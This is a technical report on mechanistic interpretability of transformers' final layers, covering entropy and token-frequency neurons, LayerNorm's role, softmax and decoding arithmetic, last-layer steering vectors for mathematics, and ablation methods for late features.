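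Stolfo and colleagues tested whether the effect went through LayerNorm by fixing each neuron's activation at its average and measuring the change in the model's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. They did this on 25,600 tokens of web text from the C4 corpus, once with the LayerNorm scale free to respond, which gives the total effect, and once with the scale frozen at its original value, which gives the direct effect. For 100 randomly chosen last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects were not significantly different. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was a small fraction of the total.

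GPT-2 Small's unembedding barely responds to some directions in the residual stream, although it maps 768 coordinates to 50,257 logits and so could respond strongly to all of them. A singular value decomposition gives 768 perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the unembedding responds to it. Sorted from largest to smallest, these values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. The remaining dozen or so directions form a near-null space, where a write lengthens the state but barely changes the logits if the normalisation scale stays fixed. All six entropy neurons write almost exclusively into this space.

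It is less clear why training leaves such a space. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout is the cause, because it randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages the network to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout. The version trained with dropout had generally lower singular values, and the difference was largest for about the ten smallest. This supports the idea, but the evidence is a single comparison in one small model.

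Entropy neurons also appeared in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The normalisation scale accounted for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. These percentages are one minus the ratio of direct to total effect, both measured as absolute changes in loss. They are not strictly shares, because the direct path and the path through the normalisation can push the loss in opposite directions.

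### Lower confidence on repeated text

Lowering the model's confidence without changing its answer can reduce the loss. In the example with a gap of 5, shrinking the gap to 4 raises the loss by about 0.01 if " Paris" is right and lowers it by about 0.99 if " Rome" is right. The write therefore reduces the average loss if the favoured token is wrong more than about 1.1% of the time.

When Stolfo and colleagues stopped neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer from rising above its average activation, the loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose where it had been confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduced the loss from that mistake.

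They studied this neuron most closely on repeated text. When they repeated 100 tokens from C4 to make a sequence of 200, the model became much more confident on the second pass, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed considerably. Preventing neuron 2378's activation from rising above its first-pass average cut the entropy on the second pass by up to a further 70%. On natural text containing a repeated string of six tokens, the reduction was at most 20%.

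The model continues repeated text mainly with induction heads, attention heads that find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues disabled the strongest induction head, in an earlier layer, by making it attend only to the first token. The average activation of neuron 2378 dropped from about 9 to about 4. It dropped only to about 8 when they instead replaced the head's output with its average on repeated text, which removes most information about the particular token being copied. So the neuron seems to respond mostly to a general signal that the text is repeating. This signal probably reaches it through other components, since the induction heads' direct input to it was often negative.

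The induction head helps determine which token the model copies, and the neuron lowers the probability the model assigns to that token. The neuron therefore has a clear causal role that is separate from selecting the token.

### Token frequency neurons

Another group of last-layer neurons also spreads its effect over the whole vocabulary, but it acts through the unembedding directly. These token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. Let $p_v$ be the frequency of token $v$ in the training text. The relevant pattern of logits is

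$$f_v = \log p_v - \text{mean}(\log p)$$

Adding $\alpha f$ to the logits multiplies the odds between tokens $A$ and $B$ by $(p_A/p_B)^\alpha$. If " the" is a thousand times as common as " Paris" and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the odds of " the" against " Paris" double.

A model that has no idea what comes next can do reasonably well by predicting tokens according to their overall frequency. Stolfo and colleagues checked this on Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, and found that its output was closer to the frequency distribution when its entropy was higher. They then fixed each last-layer neuron at its average activation and repaired the resulting logits $\ell'$ so that they had the same component along $f$ as the original logits $\ell$:

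$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell' + \frac{(\ell - \ell') \cdot f}{\lVert f \rVert^2}\, f$$

Any change in loss that remains after this repair cannot come from the frequency pattern. For most neurons the repair made little difference, but for some it removed much of the effect. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, about 60% of the effect of the strongest such neurons came from the frequency pattern.

Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M moves the output towards the frequency distribution, yet it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them brings the output closer to the frequency distribution.

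DLA does capture these contributions, but its results are easy to misread. The tokens that such a neuron raises most would probably be extremely common or extremely rare, with no shared topic. A small contribution to any one logit can also be part of a large shift across the vocabulary.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) argues that these neurons move the final state along one direction, spread across many coordinates, rather than representing token frequencies themselves. The further the state lies along this direction, the more the model relies on overall token frequency. An attention head or an artificially added vector has the same effect if it moves the state along that direction. On this account, a frequency neuron is one of several things that can move the state this way, so its individual effect is a poor measure of how much the model relies on frequency overall.

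### Removing LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through the normalisation scale, they should stop working in a model whose scale is constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average and trained the models further to let them adapt. Replacing all the standard deviations at once damaged the models irreparably, so the researchers changed one LayerNorm at a time, ending with the final one. For comparison, they gave other copies the same amount of extra training with LayerNorm intact.

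The modified models predicted text almost as well as the originals. On a filtered sample of the Pile, a large text collection, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm, and longer training didn't close the gap.

On the unfiltered Pile, the largest model's average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Three texts caused nearly all of the difference. They contained tokens or token sequences that were absent from the extra training data, and the loss on individual tokens reached the millions. LayerNorm gives the normalised state a fixed maximum length, which limits how far apart two logits can be, but the modified model has no such limit.

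In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found the same three top entropy neurons before and after removing LayerNorm. The neurons kept their large output vectors and still wrote mostly into the near-null space. In the original model, fixing all three at their average activations lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, doing so changed neither. This is strong evidence that the neurons affect entropy through LayerNorm, since their weights kept the same characteristics after it was removed.

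The modified GPT-2 Medium was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons probably explains only part of this. In GPT-2 Small, switching off the top three neurons in the comparison model lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by about 0.06. In the original GPT-2 XL, Baroni and colleagues report that removing the top three neurons changed confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. This could happen if the neurons there mostly shorten the state by cancelling something already in the near-null space.

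These models can also be used to measure how much DLA misses. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues compared the head's DLA contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final state and recomputed the scale. (They call this change the direct effect, although it includes what this report calls the norm-mediated effect.) On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the change, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. Without LayerNorm the difference was zero, as the algebra requires.

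The 49% difference may not conflict with the result for random neurons in the same model, where freezing the scale had no significant effect, because the experiments differ in two ways. The earlier test only set single neurons to their average activations, whereas Baroni and colleagues removed everything a head wrote. They also measured one token's logit, while the loss depends only on the differences between logits. If the logits are all far from zero, a small change in scale can move each of them a lot but change the differences only a little. The 49% is therefore a good reason to distrust single logit contributions, but the error in logit differences may well be smaller.

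### Tests on newer models

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2. In each model, between 0.7 and 2 of every thousand last-layer neurons were candidates. In Llama-3-8B, these neurons had smaller output vectors than other neurons. Large norm is therefore not a reliable sign of an entropy neuron, and the weight-decay argument for their importance doesn't apply to that model. Where the near-null space ends is also partly a matter of judgment. For GPT-2, Tighidet and colleagues counted 40 directions, while the earlier study used 12.

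They then tested whether entropy neurons restrain copying. Each prompt stated something false and then repeated it up to the last word, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could copy "Italy", answer "France" from memory, or give some other answer. Fixing the entropy neurons at their average activations changed which of these three types of answer the model gave in only 0.1% to 1.0% of cases. In Phi-1.5, this was still a larger effect than 99% of random sets of neurons produced. The result was similar in Llama-3-8B and GPT-2 but weaker in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B.

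Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the neurons suppress copying. The clearest support comes from prompts where the model had given neither the copied nor the remembered answer. Llama-3-8B switched to copying on 6.2% of these prompts, against about 0.2% with random neurons. Where it had answered from memory, it switched on only 0.5%, no more than with random neurons.

Another problem is that the scale can't explain these switches in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The models always chose the highest-ranked token, and these two use RMSNorm, where rescaling cannot change the ranking. Any switch in them must come from the part of the neurons' output that does reach the logits directly. The experiment shows that the selected neurons aren't perfectly neutral between tokens, but it can't measure their effect on confidence.

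*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests whether entropy neurons explain why a model's confidence changes after post-training, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The base and post-trained versions had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, and the paper concludes that these neurons can't explain the change. This conclusion seems too strong because the comparison covered only weights, and a neuron with an unchanged output vector can still have a different effect if post-training changes how strongly it activates. The comparison also included only the quarter of neurons with the largest norms, so it would miss entropy neurons with small norms, such as those in Llama-3-8B.

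### When a small contribution means a small effect

A last-layer feature with a near-zero logit contribution can still affect the logits by changing the scale of the final normalisation, but the length of its write relative to the rest of the state limits this effect. Adding a vector can't change the length of the state by more than the vector's own length. If a feature writes a vector 1% as long as everything else combined, the scale changes by at most 1%, and a gap of 5 logits changes by at most about 0.05. The change is much smaller if the write is perpendicular to the rest of the state, where even a write 10% as long as the rest lengthens the state by only 0.5%. So if a last-MLP feature has a short write and a small contribution to a logit gap, its total effect on that gap is also small. If the write is long, one has to recompute the scale without the feature, which is a short calculation.

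This check concerns one pair of tokens, and a feature can leave that pair unaffected while changing many others. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) reports that removing the whole last MLP of GPT-2 Small changed the output distribution by 0.414 in KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) on the group of tokens where that MLP mattered most. Yet the MLP made the correct token only 1.15 times as likely on average. The experiment doesn't separate changes in the normalisation scale from direct changes to other tokens' logits, so it doesn't show how much of the shift came from the normalisation.

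The choice between " Paris" and " Rome" depends more on the sign of the logit gap than on its size. In an RMSNorm model, a feature that acts only through the scale can change the gap's size but not its sign, so it can make " Rome" more likely to be sampled but can't put it ahead of " Paris".

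## From a raised logit to the generated text

The softmax turns the logits from the unembedding into probabilities, and a decoding rule selects one token. A last-layer feature changes the text only if it changes which token is selected. Raising a token's logit by 2 may change the selection almost always or almost never, depending on the other logits and the decoding rule.

### From logits to probabilities

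The softmax gives a token $v$ with logit $z_v$ the probability

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^c$. Each distribution therefore corresponds to a family of logit vectors, which *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) treats as a single set. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, and the ratio of token $A$'s probability to token $B$'s is $e^{z_A - z_B}$, whatever the other logits are.

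Suppose a feature raises the logit of one token by $\delta$ and leaves the others alone. Let $p$ be the token's probability without the feature. The rise multiplies the token's own term in the sum by $e^\delta$, so relative to the old sum that term is now $p\,e^\delta$, while the other terms still add up to $1-p$. The new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^\delta}{1 - p + p\,e^\delta}$$

Adding $\delta$ to only one token's logit multiplies that token's odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^\delta$. For $\delta = 2$ the factor is about 7.4, but the resulting change in probability depends heavily on the token's initial probability.

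| Probability before | Probability after | Increase | Fall in loss if the token is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0073 | 0.0063 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.57 |
| 0.999 | 0.99986 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

For small rises in a token's logit, its probability grows at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is highest at one half, so a feature has most influence over the text where the model is undecided. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability, so a feature can reduce it a lot while hardly changing the text. For example, adding 2 to the correct token's logit can raise its probability from 0.1% to 0.7%. This reduces the loss by almost 2 nats, but only about 6 in every 1,000 samples would come out differently.

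### Choosing the token

If a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 12 for " Paris", 11 for " Rome" and 9 for " London", their probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%.

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit. A feature that adds 2 to the logit of " Rome" raises it from 11 to 13 and puts it first. The same increase raises " London" only from 9 to 11, so the model still picks " Paris". An increase changes the chosen token only if it exceeds the gap to the leading token, and any further increase makes no difference.

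Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so even a small rise has some effect on average. Most systems let the user set a temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax. A rise of $\delta$ then multiplies the odds by $e^{\delta/T}$. With $\delta = 2$, the factor is about 55 at $T = 0.5$ and 2.7 at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. (In an RMSNorm model, a feature that makes the final normalisation scale 1.25 times as large acts exactly like a temperature of 1.25.)

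Top-p sampling brings back a threshold. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the shortest list whose probabilities sum to at least a chosen value, and samples only from that list. If the value is 0.9, " Paris" and " Rome" are enough, and " London" can't appear. Raising " London" by 1 logit has no effect on the output, because it stays off the list and the ratio between the other two is unchanged. A rise of just over 1.1 puts it on the list. Raising " Paris" by 2 instead gives it a probability of 94.6%, so it is the only token on the list and the model never picks " Rome".

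The table gives the probability that the model picks the raised token, before and after a rise of 2.

| Token raised | Greedy | Sampling, $T=1$ | Sampling, $T=0.5$ | Top-p, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Rome", 11 to 13 | 0 → 100% | 25.9 → 72.1% | 11.9 → 88.1% | 26.9 → 73.1% |
| " London", 9 to 11 | 0 → 0% | 3.5 → 21.2% | 0.2 → 10.7% | 0 → 21.2% |

The claim that a feature "changes the output" is incomplete without a decoding rule. Under sampling, one generated text is weak evidence, because the sampled tokens might have differed by chance. Showing a shift of a few percentage points requires comparing probabilities directly or drawing many samples.

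### Why related tokens rise together

The formula for $p'$ applies when one logit rises and all others stay fixed, but few features can do this. With the normalisation scale fixed, a feature with direction $d$ and activation $a$ changes the logits by $(a/s)\,W_U d$. The set of all such changes has no more dimensions than the residual stream, which is far smaller than the vocabulary. Gemma 4's vocabulary, for example, has about 262,000 tokens (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026).

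*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states that a matrix of logits for any number of prompts has rank at most $D$, the dimension of the residual stream. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) proves that log-probabilities lie in a space of at most $D+1$ dimensions. The possible extra dimension comes from subtracting the same number from all of a prompt's logits to turn them into log-probabilities.

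For each token, one direction in logit space raises only that token's logit. These directions are all perpendicular to one another, so a space of $D$ dimensions can contain at most $D$ of them. The limit is the same if all logits may also shift by a common amount, because the vocabulary is much larger than $D$. In GPT-2 Small, at most 768 tokens, or 1.5% of the vocabulary, could each have a write that raises only that token's logit, and reaching that limit would require an unembedding designed for it.

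Raising one token's logit with only small changes to the others is much easier. If GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions served all tokens equally well, the least disruptive change to the residual stream that raises one logit by 2 would change the others by only about 0.07 (root mean square). The number of dimensions alone therefore doesn't explain large side effects, which come from tokens whose rows in $W_U$ are similar.

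Suppose the unembedding rows for " Paris" and " Lyon" have equal length and a cosine of 0.6. A write along the " Paris" row that raises the " Paris" logit by 2 also raises the " Lyon" logit by 1.2, so the gap between them grows by only 0.8. A write along the part of the " Paris" row that is perpendicular to the " Lyon" row would leave the " Lyon" logit unchanged, but it would have to be 1.25 times as long to raise " Paris" by the same amount, and it could still raise the many other tokens whose rows are similar to the " Paris" row.

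When the logits of a group of tokens all rise by the same $\delta$, the formula still holds if $p$ is the group's total probability. The tokens' probabilities relative to each other don't change.

Training also acts on shared directions instead of single logits. For a prompt whose correct next token is $y$, gradient descent on the loss pushes the normalised final state in the direction

$$w_y - \sum_v p_v\,w_v$$

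that is, towards the row of the correct token and away from the average row, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured how much of the logit change that training calls for survives this translation into a change of the state. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, between 95% and 99% of its length lay in directions that no change of the final state can produce. The surviving part had a cosine of mostly 0.1 to 0.3 with the original.

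They also trained a model with a 576-dimensional state on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single token. A transformer can in principle represent this language perfectly, but learning it became harder as the vocabulary grew. With 131,072 tokens, the model did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried, although each token occurred roughly 300 times in the training data.

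The low rank restricts which combinations of logits are possible, but it doesn't prevent a particular token from having the highest probability. Godey and Artzi prove that even a two-dimensional state can give any token, in a vocabulary of any size, a probability arbitrarily close to 1. If the rows are spread evenly around a circle, a state that points along one row has a larger dot product with that row than with any other, and lengthening the state widens the gap.

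It is less clear how much this restriction harms real models. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* proposed that natural language needs a higher rank than models had at the time. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* tested that idea on next-token distributions counted from text, and found that a low-rank form fitted them much better than even the largest models did. The paper leaves open whether this result would hold for larger samples. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) found signs that the limit matters little for models with a large hidden dimension but may hurt small ones.

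### Back in through the input

Later positions can't attend to what the last block wrote at "of", so in a standard model that write can affect later computation only through the chosen token. If the model picks " Paris", it looks up the input vector for " Paris" and runs every block on it at the next position, and all later positions can attend to the results. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) describes ordinary step-by-step reasoning this way, as a path through the space of input vectors.

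The final state consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but it affects the later text only through the chosen token, and a choice among 262,000 tokens conveys at most 18 bits. If a feature raises the probability of " London" from 3.5% to 21.2% and the model picks " Paris" anyway, the model's later states contain no trace of the rise. The entire continuation may change if the model picks " London" instead.

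Small effects can add up. If a feature changes the sampled token in 1% of steps, it has a 63% chance of changing at least one token in a 100-token text. After the first change, the texts generated with and without the feature may have little in common.

Later computation also doesn't depend on how a token got there. Given the same preceding text, the model computes the same states after " Paris" whether a last-layer feature led the model to choose it, random sampling happened to select it, or a person typed it. Editing the text can therefore reproduce a last-layer feature's effect on everything that follows, which isn't true of features in earlier layers.

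When a model scores a fixed text, raising a logit can't change the model's later input, because the model receives the text's actual next token at the following step, whatever probability it gave that token. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) writes the usual loss as a sum with one term for each position. A last-MLP feature that is active at position $t$ can change only the term for position $t$. The loss measurements on entropy neurons used fixed text, so they couldn't detect any effect on later tokens.

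Most of a model's training minimises next-token prediction loss on existing text, so it adjusts a last-MLP feature only for its effect on the next token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, and training makes every token of a rewarded answer more likely. Training can therefore reinforce a last-layer write for choosing a token that leads to a good answer much later.

### A last-layer vector that improves mathematics

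One experiment that isolates this route particularly well uses steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that researchers add to the residual stream. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for each layer by reinforcement learning and left the model's weights unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 66.0% to 87.2%, as much as training all the weights did. But when every layer has a vector, it is hard to tell what each one contributes.

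Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, therefore trained a vector for one layer at a time. The vector started at zero, and the model added it to that layer's output at every position. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems at temperature 1, and an automatic checker rewarded correct final answers. The researchers then tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, using both sampling at temperature 1 and greedy decoding. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

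| Model and decoding | Unmodified | With last-layer vector | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampling | 14.3 | 29.4 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, greedy | 24.8 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sampling | 11.7 | 14.7 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, greedy | 21.5 | 21.6 | 28.4 |

In Qwen, one vector after the last block closed about half the gap to full training under sampling and about two thirds under greedy decoding. The gains were uneven. Under sampling, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 37.7% to 60.9%, but on the much harder AIME 2024 competition problems it rose only from 10.0% to 11.1%. (The six sampled scores listed for the unmodified Qwen model average 15.6, not 14.3. The lower figure does match another set of scores in the paper, which probably averages 32 attempts at each AIME and AMC problem.)

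Only the final normalisation and the unembedding act on this vector, so it can favour some tokens over others but can't improve any calculation inside the network. To find out which tokens it favours, Sinii and colleagues compared it with the rows of the unembedding. The closest match was "To", with a cosine of 0.37. Several related tokens were close behind, including "To" with a leading space and "to" after a hyphen or an underscore, as one would expect, because tokens with similar rows get similar boosts to their logits. The comparison left out the final normalisation, whose gain can change how much the vector contributes to each logit, so the result needed to be checked against actual outputs.

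They next measured how the vector changed token probabilities on 1,000 training problems. The largest increases were again for "To", mainly at the first token of the answer, even though the model adds the same vector at every position. Under the softmax, the effect of a fixed rise in a token's logit depends on how probable the token already was. "To" is a plausible way to begin a solution, so its probability can change a lot there. In the middle of a sentence its probability is usually close to zero, and it stays small even when the odds are multiplied by a large factor.

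Finally, they removed the vector and put "To" at the start of the unmodified model's answer. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points under both decoding rules, about 75% of the vector's gain. Because later computation depends only on which token is there, this test isolates the first token's share of the effect. It also shows that the original blocks do all the mathematics. The paper doesn't establish why "To" helps so much, but an opening such as "To find the value of" probably leads the model to work through the problem. The remaining quarter of the gain must come from the vector's effects on other tokens, at the start of the answer or later.

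The Llama result is much weaker. The vector raised sampled accuracy by 3 points, about a fifth of the gap to full training, and had almost no effect under greedy decoding. It was also not closely aligned with any single token. The closest were "final" and "Step", with cosines of 0.12 and 0.11, and "Step" gained the most probability at the start of answers. Starting the unmodified model's answers with "Step" improved accuracy under both decoding rules, and improved it more than the vector did under greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector, which can't be limited to the first position, also disturbs later steps.

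Switching the unmodified Llama model from sampling to greedy decoding raised its accuracy from 11.7% to 21.5%, far more than the vector did. Some of the vector's gain under sampling may therefore come from making the model's choices less random, which would explain why the gain disappears under greedy decoding. The Qwen result doesn't have this problem, since the vector added 13.9 points under greedy decoding too.

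The vector raised accuracy more when it was trained one block earlier, where the final block could process it. A vector trained on the output of Qwen's second-to-last layer reached 36.9% accuracy under sampling, compared with 29.4% for the last layer. When the researchers let this vector bypass the final block, its accuracy fell to about the level of the last-layer vector. When they let it bypass only the attention sublayer, it kept more than half of its gain, so the last MLP accounts for much of the additional accuracy. A vector trained between the last attention sublayer and the last MLP reached 38.8%. It promoted "To" and the markers that begin Python comments, and it favored words such as "calculations" over "solution".

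The experiment shows that a last-layer write can greatly change how well a model solves problems, entirely through the tokens it promotes. It doesn't show that features in ordinary models often do this. The researchers trained the vector for its effect on whole answers, and the model added it at every position, whereas a natural feature is active only in some contexts and gets its weights mostly from next-token training. The effect also depended on the unmodified model beginning its answers badly, so a model that already began with "To" would have gained little.

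### Designs in which something else reads the final state

Some recent models do have another component that reads the last layer's output. The most common is a multi-token prediction module, which predicts tokens beyond the next one. According to *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), frontier models now ship with such modules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the equations for one design. The first module takes the main model's final representation $h_i^0$ at position $i$, joins it to the input vector of the next token $t_{i+1}$, and multiplies the result by a matrix $M_1$:

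$$h_i^{\prime\,1} = M_1\left[\text{RMSNorm}(h_i^{0})\,;\,\text{RMSNorm}(\text{Emb}(t_{i+1}))\right]$$

The result passes through the module's own transformer block and then through the main model's output head, which predicts $t_{i+2}$. Because that block contains attention, a last-layer feature at "of" can also affect the module's predictions at later positions.

This matters most during training. DeepSeek trained the modules to improve the main model, and its report suggests that they may lead the model to prepare its representations for later tokens. A last-layer feature in such a model may therefore exist partly because a module uses it. If the feature contributes little to the next token's logits, it isn't necessarily useless, and it doesn't necessarily work through the normalisation scale.

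At inference, one can discard DeepSeek's modules, leaving only the unembedding to read the final state, or use them for speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a drafter that needs less compute than the main model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them. The drafter that Google trained for Gemma 4 takes the main model's last-layer activations and token embeddings as input and proposes tokens one after another. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) explains that speculative decoding preserves the main model's output distribution because the main model accepts or rejects each proposal. A feature that helps the drafter guess correctly therefore speeds up generation without changing the probability of any text.

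Models that reason in "latent" steps feed the final state itself back into the network. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, Coconut, and tested it on GPT-2. A special marker after the question switches the model to latent mode, in which it uses its final state, after the final normalisation, as the next input vector without choosing a token. After a set number of latent steps, a second marker switches the model back to ordinary text. In latent mode, the first block at the next position receives every last-layer feature directly, and all later blocks can respond to them.

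A logit contribution then loses its usual meaning, because the model doesn't choose a token at a latent step. One can still multiply the latent state by the unembedding, and a feature may appear to raise " Paris". Hao and colleagues left those positions out of the loss, so training rewards the latent state only for helping the model predict the text that comes afterwards, not for resembling the next word.

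*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the general form of these models as $e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the final state and $g$ either leaves it unchanged or applies a learned transformation. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) criticises the unchanged version because the model's first layers were trained on token embeddings, which lie in a different space from final states. *LaTER* (2026) addresses this mismatch without training, using a map built from the model's input embeddings and the pseudo-inverse of its unembedding.

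Other methods feed back a soft embedding, typically the average of all token embeddings weighted by their probabilities. A feature can then affect later computation without changing which token is decoded. For example, if a feature raises " London" from 3.5% to 21.2% while " Paris" stays first, the next input contains more of the " London" embedding, which can affect later blocks even though " London" never appears in the text.

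## Testing a late feature by intervention

Sinii and colleagues showed what their last-layer vector did by comparing the model's answers with and without it. The same approach works for features that a model learned in ordinary training. The experimenter changes the feature's activation, lets the change affect some or all of the model, and measures the output. The interpretation of the result depends on the new activation and on which parts of the model the change can affect.

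### Choosing a replacement value

Ablation replaces a feature's activation $a$ with another value $a'$. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the feature's mean activation over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its activation on another prompt.

These can give very different results for the same feature. In the three-coordinate model from the DLA example, a feature with activation 5 contributed 2.8 to the logit of " Paris", or 0.56 per unit of activation. Suppose its activation averages 0.1 on web text and 4 on prompts that ask for a city, and is 4.5 on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The table gives the change in the " Paris" logit with the normalisation scale held fixed.

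| Replacement | New activation | Change in logit | Comparison that the test makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2.80 | With the feature switched off |
| Mean over web text | 0.1 | −2.74 | With ordinary text |
| Mean over city prompts | 4 | −0.56 | With other prompts that ask for a city |
| Colosseum prompt | 4.5 | −0.28 | With a prompt whose answer is " Rome" |

All four numbers are correct. They suggest that the feature mostly promotes cities in general, since its contribution is nearly as large when the answer is " Rome". Someone who ran only the zero ablation could easily mistake it for a "Paris" feature.

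Zero is a natural replacement value for a sparse-autoencoder feature, which is inactive on most text, but a less natural one for an attention head, whose output is almost never the zero vector. A mean can also be a value that the feature never takes, for example if its activation is always either 0 or 10. Resampling uses only activations that occur in practice, but the result depends on which prompt supplied them. In their study of layer ablations, McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each test and still found that results varied substantially between prompts.

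### Total, direct, indirect and norm-mediated effects

Suppose the intervention takes place at the position that makes the prediction. Later sublayers may respond, and $h$ is the total change in what they write there. The final state then moves from $x$ to

$$x' = x + (a'-a)\,d + h$$

and the normalisation scale moves from $s$ to $s'$. For a token with the folded unembedding row $w$, the total effect on the logit is

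$$\frac{w\cdot x'}{s'}-\frac{w\cdot x}{s} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{(a'-a)\,(w\cdot d)}{s}}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{w\cdot h}{s}}_{\text{indirect}} \;+\; \underbrace{\left(\frac{1}{s'}-\frac{1}{s}\right) w\cdot x'}_{\text{norm-mediated}}$$

McGrath and colleagues define the first three of these effects as experiments. To get the total effect, change the component and let everything after it respond. To get the direct effect, change it and reset every other component to its original output. The indirect effect comes from doing the opposite, which means leaving the component alone and giving the later ones the outputs they would have had after the change. (For an early feature, part of the change in scale comes from $h$, so where the indirect effect ends and the norm-mediated effect begins is partly a convention.)

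After the last block there are no later sublayers, so $h$ is zero. What remains is the earlier formula for a feature's effect through the final normalisation, now for any replacement value. If $z$ is the original logit, leaving aside any LayerNorm bias, and DE is the direct effect, then

$$\text{total effect} = \text{DE} + \left(\frac{s}{s'}-1\right)(z+\text{DE})$$

The effect of ablating a feature in the last MLP can be calculated without running the blocks again. Predicting a change of rank is even easier in an RMSNorm model. If " Paris" leads " Rome" by $g$ and the feature contributes $c$ to that lead, the lead without the feature is $(s/s')(g-c)$, where $s$ and $s'$ are the final norm's RMS values before and after the ablation. Since $s/s'$ is always positive, " Rome" overtakes " Paris" exactly when $c$ is larger than $g$.

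An experiment is still useful for seeing how often this happens across many prompts and what the model then writes. For features in earlier layers, an experiment is usually necessary, because $h$ depends on how the remaining blocks respond.

### A feature that predicts "board"

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) report one of the clearest ablations of a late feature. They trained an autoencoder on the attention output in the last layer of GELU-2L, a small two-layer research model. One of its features is active when the current token appeared earlier in the text and "board" followed it, such as at the second "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard. A single induction head produces almost all of the feature's activation.

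When Kissane and colleagues multiplied the feature's direction by the attention output matrix and the unembedding, "board" had the highest direct logit of any token. They ablated the feature wherever it was active in 10 million tokens of text and measured the change in loss. Examples where "board" was the correct next token accounted for 82% of the total increase in loss.

This is good evidence that the interpretation of the feature based on its weights was right. But the 82% measures how specific the effect is, not how large. It would be the same if the loss had risen a hundred times as much, and it doesn't show how often the model's top token changed. The other 18% came from examples where a token other than "board" was correct. Lowering the logit of "board" should reduce the loss on those examples, so the feature must also have been doing something else, such as raising the logits of other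 tokens or changing what the last MLP wrote. Because this is an attention feature, the last MLP can respond to the ablation, so the measured total effect may include an indirect part.

The model doesn't always need this feature to predict "board". In one test, a sentence described a student running her fingernails over a "chalk", and the model confidently predicted "board" while the feature was inactive. The feature became active when the researchers added a chalkboard earlier in the sentence. It is therefore part of one way the model predicts "board", but not the only way.

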